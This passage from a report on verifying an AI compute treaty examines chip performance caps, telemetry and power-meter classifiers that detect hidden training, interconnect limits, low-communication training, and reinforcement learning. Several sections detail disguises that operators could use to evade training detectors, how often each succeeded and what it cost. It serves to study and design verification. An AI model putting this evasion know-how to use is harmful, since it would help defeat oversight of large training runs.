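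The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May that supplying chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence even if the company operates elsewhere. But until November, a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data centre that owned the chips. Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, and their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

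These other sources of computing power could bias the evidence in either direction. If a company credits a model to H20s but secretly did part of the training on H100s, the H20 looks more capable than it is. But a company with stockpiled or rented H100s would sensibly train on those and use its H20s for inference. The H20's reputation as an inference chip may therefore partly reflect its owners' access to H100s. If a worldwide cap left them with nothing better, they might use H20s for training too.

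The results are also harder to generalise because DeepSeek and Tencent employ some of the best engineers in the field, and a less capable team might get much less from the same chips. Failed runs on H20s would rarely become public. For a treaty, though, the best teams matter most, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods.

The H20's peak speed of 148 TFLOP/s and its fast links would make it a usable training chip even if Tencent had never used it for training.

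### Chips built for inference

Chips designed for inference avoid some of these complications because their makers had no reason to design them around a legal limit. The makers' published specifications show how much these chips differ from training chips.

| Chip | Maker's intended use | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Inferentia2 | Inference | 190 (16-bit) | 0.82 | 32 |
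| Amazon Trainium | Training | 190 (16-bit) | 0.82 | 32 |
| Groq, first generation | Inference | 188 (16-bit) | 80 | 0.23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Prefill and recommendation | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1.6 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Decode and training | 1,000 (8-bit) | 4.0 | 144 |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference | About 10,100 (4-bit) | 8.6 | 288 |
| Google TPU 8t | Training | About 12,600 (4-bit) | 6.5 | 216 |

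**Amazon's** second-generation Inferentia and its first Trainium chip have the same type of core, the same arithmetic and the same memory. They differ mainly in how they connect to other chips, which is evidence that someone could train a large model on Inferentia. When Amazon announced its investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2023, it said that Anthropic would use Trainium and Inferentia to "build, train, and deploy" its models. This is only weak evidence that anyone has trained a large model on Inferentia, because Amazon did not specify which chip would do which job.

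**Groq's** chip is far more specialised. Each one has only 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes at least 300 chips. Training that model at the usual 16 bytes per weight would take about 4,900 chips before counting any intermediate results, or about 1,800 with the more compact FP8-LM method.

This would be inconvenient, but 4,900 Groq chips would also have as much peak 16-bit speed as about 930 H100s, and each Groq chip has a higher peak than an H20. An operator would have to write software for the backward pass, because Groq's compiler plans every step of a calculation in advance and was built for inference, and would also need links that could keep thousands of chips supplied with data. No large training run on Groq chips is known, and it is unclear how much of their peak speed such a run could use.

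The export rules' January 2026 definition of memory bandwidth counts only the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM. Groq's chip has no DRAM, so its bandwidth under the rules is zero, even though its memory is about 20 times as fast as the H20's. A treaty that capped memory bandwidth would need a broader definition to cover such chips.

In 2025, **Huawei** announced two versions of its Ascend 950 that use the same silicon but different memory. It sells the version with cheaper, slower memory for prefill, and planned the version with faster memory for decode and training. Training's arithmetic is more like prefill's, but training also needs plenty of memory and some bandwidth, and Huawei evidently thinks one chip can suit both decode and training. A rule that allowed only decode chips would therefore allow the better training chip. The prefill version could probably also be used for training,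 since large 8-bit matrix multiplications need no more than its 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

**Google** split its eighth generation of AI chips, announced in 2026, into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The inference chip has about 80% of the training chip's four-bit speed, but more memory and bandwidth. Google designed the training chips to work in groups of up to 9,600 and the inference chips in groups of about a thousand. Training on the inference chip would be less efficient, but the difference is much smaller than between an H100 and an H20.

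### How bad at training a chip would have to be

A verifier could ignore a facility because of its chips only if they were far worse at training than any of these. Suppose the verifier wants 10,000 chips to take at least ten years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each chip could then sustain no more than about 0.3 TFLOP/s in training. At 40% utilisation, an H100 sustains about 1,250 times as much, and an H20 almost 190 times as much. A Groq chip would be slow enough only if training used less than 0.2% of its peak speed.

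No one has shown that a mainstream inference chip is that bad at training, and chipmakers have little commercial reason to make one that is. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and list them among the mechanisms that need an early start, along with secure data centres and better tracking of existing chips. The products sold since then are consistent with that rating, but they suggest that a government would have to commission such a chip, because the market is not producing one.

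One experimental chip comes close to allowing only inference. In February 2026, the start-up Taalas presented a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, built permanently into its circuits. Training has to change the weights, and this chip cannot change its main ones, although it has some ordinary memory for small add-on sets of weights. Fixing the weights in this way would be a far stronger safeguard against training than slowing the chip's arithmetic.

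The drawback is that each new model needs a new chip. Most AI companies would find that hard to accept while models improve every few months. The drawback would matter much less under a treaty that stopped the development of more powerful models, but governments would still have to replace or monitor the millions of general-purpose chips that already exist.

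## Tests of recognising training from a chip's physical activity

No chip now on sale has a limit that blocks training but spares inference. A dynamic throttle that took effect only during training could come closer, but it would need a trigger, which Ma and Forzani left to others.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, suggest filling the gap with a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types. It would monitor the telemetry of every chip covered by the rules, and hardware restrictions would automatically slow any workload that broke the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related design for licensed chips, in which a meter tracks a quantity such as energy use and a throttle limits any chip without a valid licence. Experiments so far have tested classifiers, but not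 in combination with automatic hardware restrictions.

### Physical signs of training

A single reading of a chip's activity is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. Some prefill workloads matched training almost exactly. Detectors therefore look for patterns over time.

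During training, the forward and backward passes keep the chip's calculating units busy. The weight update then reads and writes large amounts of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this dip is the clearest sign of training. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together roughly once a second to exchange gradients, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls. Scher and Thiergart cite swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1, but expect that an operator could hide them cheaply.

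Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy use. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. An operator cannot avoid using this extra energy, but it could claim to have processed three times as many tokens for its users. A verifier can therefore detect training from energy use only if it can independently check how much inference took place.

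Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss if it measured only total energy. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, they found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The energy per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

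With the tightest restrictions considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for H100s, a facility with 10,000 of them could still have enough unexplained capacity to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Total energy is therefore a weak check, and most of the useful evidence is in the pattern of power use.

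Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of computing grow more alike.

### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. They took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the chip. The readings do not include the model's weights or data.

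The team made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, here 400. It divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features of each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. On runs not used to fit it, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

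The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not used to fit it. When the team fitted it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly in every case.

To test the classifier against an uncooperative operator, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing disguises and refitting the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. The final classifier caught every family it had seen examples of. When they withheld one family at a time, accuracy on the unseen family averaged 92%, but was below 90% for five families.

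Two of the families of disguises relied on the operator having obtained an earlier version of the classifier and studied how it worked. Against that version, these disguises succeeded up to 94% of the time. When the refitted classifier had not seen them, it caught 87% of one family and 43% of the other, its lowest rate for any family. A verifier would therefore need to keep its classifier secret and continue looking for new disguises.

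Disguises that spread training over several chips were easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of them, even when its own training data included none from that family. This is encouraging, because a run large enough to break the treaty needs many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one server, and large runs use thousands.

The study's inference runs also did not include a service handling many users at once, which is what most chips in a large inference fleet would be doing. The results depend on the operator being unable to falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protected hardware. An outside meter can detect some activity that the chip's own readings miss. On one desktop computer, some of the disguises raised the power used by the rest of the machine to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

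### Power meters that the verifier owns

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, instead of using the chip's own readings, and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to train it. Sampling 256 times more slowly lowered the accuracy only to about 95%, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

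They then added 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested a classifier on each kind in turn after fitting it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three kinds, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind and did not test it against an operator who knew about it.

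The inference recordings contain only prefill. This made the test harder in one way, since prefill resembles training, but it left out decode, the stage in which a chatbot writes its answers.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so a verifier might prefer one meter for a whole facility. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this in simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method tracks the roughly once-a-second rhythm in a large training run's power draw, even when the rhythm drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

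Only one of eight disguises defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A full day gives the meter many more chances to detect training, and only 13% of the runs disguised this way went undetected. The traces came from a mathematical model of a data centre, so the method still needs testing on a real one. It also detects any load with a similar rhythm, even if that load isn't training.

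### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A verifier could instead check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in 2024 as a way to make training harder to disguise. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running permitted inference, and record the power draw. They would then monitor only the power draw, and return if it stopped matching the recording.

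*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. Although the detector learned only from declared work (prefill, decode and idling), it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

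The chip was idle for nearly all of the time covered by the false-alarm figure, so the figure offers limited reassurance. Only 28 minutes of the test were declared inference. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

The method depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the detector flagged all prefill as undeclared. With a reference recorded in a few minutes on one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. These failures are obvious to the verifier, but it is more dangerous if some training gets into the recordings, because the detector may then miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the detector with known examples of training.

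Kimpson used one small model with 168 million weights. A real operator runs many models and updates them often, and each new workload would need its own recording. If an alarm slowed the chip automatically, a company's new model would run slowly until inspectors had come to record it.

Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. The version fitted on examples of disguised training flagged all of Kimpson's prefill as training. The version fitted without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed every window of the best-hidden training run. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy therefore did not carry over to another team's workloads, even on the same type of chip.

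### Tests that trust neither the chip nor its computer

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder situation, in which the operator may have tampered with both the chip and the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip problems to solve and times the answers, rather than relying on readings. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to answer.

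The tests used four kinds of problem on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100. Three of the problems load different parts of the chip with calculations. The fourth checks whether the chip's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for an answer that depends on all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late.

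This shows whether a chip is in use, but not what it is doing. The competing workloads in the experiments were all language models running inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not measure rates of false alarms or missed detections. The calculation problems also use a lot of power and slow legitimate work, and the memory test occupies most of the chip's memory. The approach would be better suited to chips that an operator has declared idle than to chips that are supposed to be serving users.

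### What disguise costs

Scher and Thiergart estimated, without measuring it, that an operator could disguise training for about 20% extra. They gave this figure as an example when discussing chip utilisation, and thought power draw had similar problems.

The newer studies give higher costs for the disguises they tested:

| Detector | Detection of the hardest disguise | Cost of that disguise |
|---|---|---|
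| Rahman and Tajdari: nine readings from the chip | 43% | Not reported |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one chip | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 34–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter | 27% of five-minute observations at worst, 87% of runs over a day | 93–267% more computing |

Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. The hardest disguise also restricts which parts of the model the operator can change, which makes it less useful for developing a new model. The disguise that worked best against the simulated facility meter did not slow the chips, but it made each training step less effective. In small experiments, the model needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same loss.

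Simple detectors can be fooled with much less loss of speed, as Scher and Thiergart expected. In the same simulations, one disguise hid 88% of observations from tests that looked for a fixed rhythm, without slowing training. Nobody has shown that the disguises in the table are the ones that slow training least. Each team invented its own and tried only a few, whereas a government could spend years looking for better ones.

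Even the higher costs might not deter a government. The earlier example run, at six times the treaty's limit, used up about $3.5 million of H100 hardware. At 3.7 times the cost, it would use up about $13 million. Scher and Thiergart's 20% figure now looks too low for a well-designed detector, but they are still right that a state could afford the extra cost. The operator's bigger problem is that it could still be caught after paying it.

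### False alarms in a large fleet

A 3% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones in a large fleet that is mostly doing inference. Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, but hidden training should be rare under a treaty. The table applies the experiments' error rates to a single check of 100,000 chips.

| Chips secretly training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
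|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 75% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 97% |
| None | 0 | 3,060 | 100% |

Suppose each alarm cuts the chip's speed by 80%, the loss that Ma and Forzani's strongest throttle caused in prefill, until the next check 30 seconds later. If false alarms are random, about 3% of chips doing permitted work are slow at any moment and the fleet loses 2.4% of its capacity, which many operators could tolerate.

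But large models run on several chips at once, and one slow chip holds up the others. In a group of eight, the chance that at least one chip is throttled in any given window is 22%, so the loss rises to about 18%. The system would be unworkable if throttled chips had to wait for an inspector to clear them, because the average chip doing only permitted work would set off a false alarm within about 16 minutes, and 98% of the fleet would be slow after an hour.

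The verifier could wait for several flagged windows before acting. Kimpson's detector, for example, raises an alarm only when it flags three windows out of five. If errors were random, that rule would cut a 3% false-alarm rate to about 0.03%. But they are probably not random. A classifier that mistakes one company's prefill for training is likely to do so every time, and waiting for more windows would not help. False alarms would then fall mainly on a few services, such as those that read long documents, and these services might be slow almost permanently.

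Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can also raise the confidence the classifier needs before it flags a chip. This reduces false alarms but lets more training through, and the throttle doesn't slow training that the classifier misses. If the classifier caught the hardest disguise in 43% of windows, a single chip would still train at about 66% of its normal speed. A run that synchronises many chips would slow down more, unless the disguise worked on all of them at the same times.

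With these error rates, the test is better suited to deciding where to send inspectors. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation. Inspectors can also look at results from many chips together. Checking 1,000 chips once each would produce about 31 false alarms if none were training. If all of them were training under the disguise that is hardest to detect, a 43% detection rate would produce about 430 alarms.

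## Joining many capped chips, and limits on the links between them

A cap limits each chip separately, so an operator can compensate by using more chips, such as 67,000 H20s in place of 10,000 H100s. American export controls are based on the assumption that buyers will not combine weaker chips this way, but Ansari points out that they include no way to check.

Huawei already sells a system that makes up for slower chips by joining many of them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists this system, the 384-chip CloudMatrix, at 230 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s reaches 162 petaFLOP/s, although each GB200 is about four times as fast as each Huawei chip.

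### What the extra chips cost

The table estimates what an operator would need to finish the example run in 18 days. Hardware costs use the reported chip prices, doubled to cover servers and networking, as in Rahman's cost model. The failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. The last row assumes that a chip with 1% of the H100's speed would have the same price and power draw as an H20.

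| Speed of each chip | Chips | Hardware cost | Power for the chips | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | $0.5–0.6 billion | 7 MW | 5 hours |
| H20 (15% of an H100) | 67,000 | $1.6–2.0 billion | 27 MW | 45 minutes |
| 1% of an H100 | 1,000,000 | $24–30 billion | 400 MW | 3 minutes |

A large company could afford the chips in the second row. The third row lists five times as many chips as the largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues recorded in March 2025, and their power demand would be hard to hide.

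The chips in an ordinary training run work in lockstep, so one failure can stop all of them. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated such failures at Google, assuming that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as Meta's did. Even when the system could drop failed chips and carry on, useful work fell from 88% of capacity with 150,000 chips to 58% with 1.2 million. Dividing the 1.2 million chips into eight groups that did not wait for one another brought useful work back to 88%. Failures therefore make a huge cluster less efficient but do not rule it out.

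Communication between chips may be a harder limit. Large training runs usually divide the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model. The groups exchange gradients before every update, so more groups need a bigger network. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* warns that a poor link slows a whole group of chips, to the point where adding more chips no longer helps.

Each group also needs enough text to process. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, each group of 128 chips in the Llama 3.1 run processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens between updates. If the same work were spread over 6.7 times as many groups, each would get two or three sequences. With a hundred times as many groups, each would get less than one, so the operator would have to split sequences between groups or use more text for each update. Beyond a certain amount, extra text barely improves the update. Adding chips is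 therefore a workable way to compensate for a cap like the H20's, but probably not for a hundredfold cut.

### Proposals to limit the links

In 2023, the US Commerce Department asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of America's. That would address the number of chips directly, but it would require a reliable count of them.

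Another approach is to cap the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the "fixed set", in which a manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. Chips within the pod can exchange data at full speed, but the pod's connection to the outside is very slow.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes an adjustable version, in which each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and block connections beyond a limit that only an authorised body could raise. Repairs are a problem for fixed sets, because a pod has to accept replacements for failed chips without letting the operator add extra ones.

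Both versions need security features built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart's version works with existing chips. Special network equipment would have a physical switch between a fast and a slow setting, and inspectors and cameras would check the switch's position. The limit would be easy to reverse, which is convenient if the rules change but makes it easier for a country to abandon the agreement.

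A cap on the links between chips can hinder training while allowing inference, because copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training but can work independently during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Training produces one gradient per weight. At two bytes per gradient, each copy must send and receive 1.34 trillion bytes per update. With one update every 10 seconds, each copy's traffic is 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, sending and receiving combined.

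The estimate for inference assumes at most 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, so a pod of 72 chips needs to move about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second. Training needs about 100,000 times as much, a far larger difference than any that a cap on the chip itself could use.

### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher, using two servers with two A100s each. In one comparison, training sent an average of about 1 GB/s between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kB/s. Other training runs, on two language models of different designs, averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

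They proposed a limit of 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart had worried that such limits might rule out services that generate images or video. In the test, image generation peaked at about 700 kB/s with one request every two seconds, close to the limit but within it. Video caused less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

Loading a model quickly would exceed the limit. At 1 MB/s, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 GB) would take 39 hours to load. Scher and Thiergart's example limit was stricter, at 1 megabit per second (0.125 MB/s), and loading Llama 3.1 405B under it would take about 75 days. They suggest allowing a fast transfer every 48 hours or so. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, and point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, whereas training needs both.

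The prototype is a monitoring program that runs on the operator's own machines, and its developers call it "trivially spoofable". It reads traffic only every 15 seconds, so short bursts can fail to trigger the first alarm, although a second alarm goes off when traffic reaches 2 GB per hour. A real system would also have to cover every possible channel between servers, including hidden ones.

Even with perfect monitoring, a link cap would not stop training inside a pod. It may not stop LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so exchanges fewer gradients, or reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate rollouts. It also would not show whether a pod is running a permitted model or a forbidden one.

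### Training with less communication

The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 assumes that copies exchange gradients after every step, but they do not have to. In a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each copy trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights.

Suppose a weight starts at 3 in two copies of a model. After 100 training steps, it has risen to 3.10 in one copy and 3.14 in the other. The copies exchange their changes, average them to 0.12, and continue from 3.12. This takes one exchange instead of 100. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

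The drawback is that the copies drift apart, so some of their work cancels out in the averaging. Rahman models the loss by multiplying several efficiency factors. Less frequent exchange wastes 2% to 10% of the computing, and compression wastes about 1%. Drift usually causes the largest loss, leaving 15% to 90% of the computing useful. Overall efficiency falls as the number of groups grows, from about 80% for a training run at MIRI's proposed treaty limit to 15% for one the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

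Published results have improved quickly. Rahman describes Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind at the time. It trained a model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's limit, and the model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and compression shrank the updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality.

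Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Their method can also mix chips of different generations. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all the copies agree exactly after each exchange, which makes training less sensitive to failed connections.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a low-communication run on their servers, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts to get round it.

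That conclusion is less secure if the operator also compresses the updates, a case they do not report testing. Moving 100 GB at 1 MB/s takes up to 28 hours, a severe delay for a run that would normally take an hour or two. Compression like Covenant-72B's would shrink the 100 GB to about 0.7 GB, which takes less than 12 minutes to move. The limit might then barely slow the training of a small model.

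### How much of the gap is left

Scher and Thiergart allowed for such methods when they chose their example limit. In ordinary training, a pod of 128 H100s working on Llama 3.1 405B would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. They assumed that an operator could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by another factor of 100, which cuts the traffic to 13 MB/s. Their limit of 0.125 MB/s would still slow that run by a factor of about 100.

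Lucid Computing, a company developing its own system of link caps, recommends a much looser limit. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* defines a pod as a rack of 72 GB200s and sets the limit at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s), which is high enough for busy services that process many images.

The table compares estimates of the traffic into one pod.

| Workload | Pod | Traffic (MB/s) |
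|---|---|---|
| Text inference (Scher and Thiergart) | 128 H100s | 0.085 |
| Text inference (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 72 chips | 1.4 |
| Text inference (Lucid Computing) | 72 GB200s | 5–6 |
| Image-heavy inference (Lucid Computing) | 72 GB200s | 30–60 |
| Ordinary training | 128 H100s | 131,000 |
| Low-communication training, as assumed in 2024 | 128 H100s | 13 |
| The same, with 500 steps between exchanges and 146-fold compression | 128 H100s | 1.8 |

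The last row combines results from separate experiments and ignores any loss of quality, so it is optimistic for the operator. Still, the estimates for low-communication training now overlap with those for inference. Scher and Thiergart thought better training methods were unlikely to close the gap between the two. A verifier could widen the gap again by making operators compress their text, or by giving pods that handle images a separate limit and closer supervision.

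Rahman's simulations suggest that a tight limit would still be expensive to get round. They model reaching 10^25 FLOP within about two years, using only groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s. The estimated hardware cost is $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit equals 8 megabits per second. But the simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights, so the steep rise in cost at the slowest speeds is uncertain.

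Rahman nevertheless advises against bandwidth caps, rating them weak against states and extremely burdensome. That judgement concerns secret sites with ordinary internet connections, which a government could slow only by slowing everyone's internet. It doesn't concern declared data centres, where inspectors know where the cables are. For secret sites, Rahman prefers a chip registry, whistleblower rewards, short-notice inspections and mandatory registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory. The registration rule would raise the cost of an illicit training run of 10^25 FLOP by about 50%.

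*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also predicts that fixed sets will become less useful as distributed training improves, and recommends them only alongside measures that track total computing.

Lucid Computing's design restricts each pod's memory and the routing of requests, as well as the speed of the links. Each pod has only enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Training a model ten times as large would take the memory of 36 to 71 pods, so the parts of a single copy of the model would have to communicate across the slow links at every step. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it hard for one pod to pass results to another. The company estimates that such a training run would need at least 350 times as much computing as usual.

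An AI research tool produced the calculations behind that figure, and no one has built or tested the system. The estimate drops to as low as 25 if the operator can choose which pods share a router. It does not apply to models that fit in one pod. For those, the link limit of 1 gigabit per second matches the cheapest case in Rahman's simulations.

### Comparison with the other caps

| Cap | Does it single out training? | Cost to honest users | Readiness |
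|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Partly: it spares small-batch decode but slows prefill as much as training | More chips for long prompts and large batches | On sale, as in the H20 |
| Memory bandwidth | No: it slows decode more than training | Slower answers | On sale, as in the RTX Pro 6000D |
| Precision | No: developers have trained large models mostly in 8 bits, and at least one mostly in 4 | Depends on which formats are removed | No chip designed to block training this way |
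| Links between pods | Yes for ordinary training of large models, much less for low-communication methods | Small for text; slow model loading and possible limits on images | Software prototype; no secure version yet |

Scher and Thiergart rate link caps as highly feasible and expect them to take less than two years to develop. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software limits within a few weeks. A version that withstands a hostile government would take longer because it needs trustworthy equipment and physical security around every pod.

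The burden on users also depends on how strict the design is. Under Lucid Computing's design, pods could only answer requests. Web searches and other tools would have to run elsewhere, and the user's software would have to resend the whole conversation with each message, because a follow-up might reach a different pod. Developers could adapt ordinary chat services fairly easily, but the restrictions would hamper fine-tuning and experimental work much more.

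A link cap works best combined with a speed cap. On its own, it still lets chips within each pod train at full speed. At 40% utilisation, one rack of 72 GB200s would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six months without sending any gradients outside the rack. If its chips were slowed as much as the H20 is relative to the H100, reaching the limit would take more than three years, and the link cap would make it harder to save time by adding racks. Honest users would then face the drawbacks of both caps.

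## Reinforcement learning, where training consists largely of inference

The models in the earlier examples learn from existing text, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores on its own outputs. The chips usually spend most of their time producing those outputs, which is inference, so a cap that allowed inference would also allow much of this kind of training.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

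Suppose a model learning to solve maths problems writes eight answers to one problem, and a checking program gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. If two answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common method called GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The weight update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers had the same score, their adjusted scores would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

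Each answer is a rollout. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the cycle into four steps:

| Step | What happens | Kind of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | The model writes several answers to each problem | Inference (prefill and decode) |
| Scoring | A program checks the answers, or another model judges them | Ordinary processor work, or inference |
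| Weight update | The training program runs forward and backward passes on the scored answers and changes the weights | Training |
| Sending the weights | The generating chips receive the new weights | Data transfer, as when loading a model |

Rollouts run on the same software as a commercial chatbot. They differ from ordinary chatbot use mainly in timing, because a training update often has to wait for the slowest answers. The generating and training software must also compute nearly the same probability for each token, or the update will be wrong.

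### How much of a run is rollouts

Published figures for inference's share of training time range from about half to over 95%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports one of the lowest shares, for a small model, and *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share on software tasks. The shares are higher in *R³L* (2026), which tests a training method on H20s, and in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures energy instead of time for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

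| Source | Model (weights) | Chips | Task | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 4 A40s | Problems with checkable answers | At least 50% of time |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 (8 billion) | 32 H800s | Software engineering | 54% of time |
| *R³L* | Qwen3 (4 billion) | 16 H20s | Household text game | 79% of rollout and update time |
| *R³L* | Qwen3 (4 billion) | 16 H20s | Maths | 90% of rollout and update time |
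| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 16 chips | Long reasoning | 87% of time |
| Morrison and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think (32 billion) | 224 H100s | Reasoning and instructions | 87% of post-training energy |

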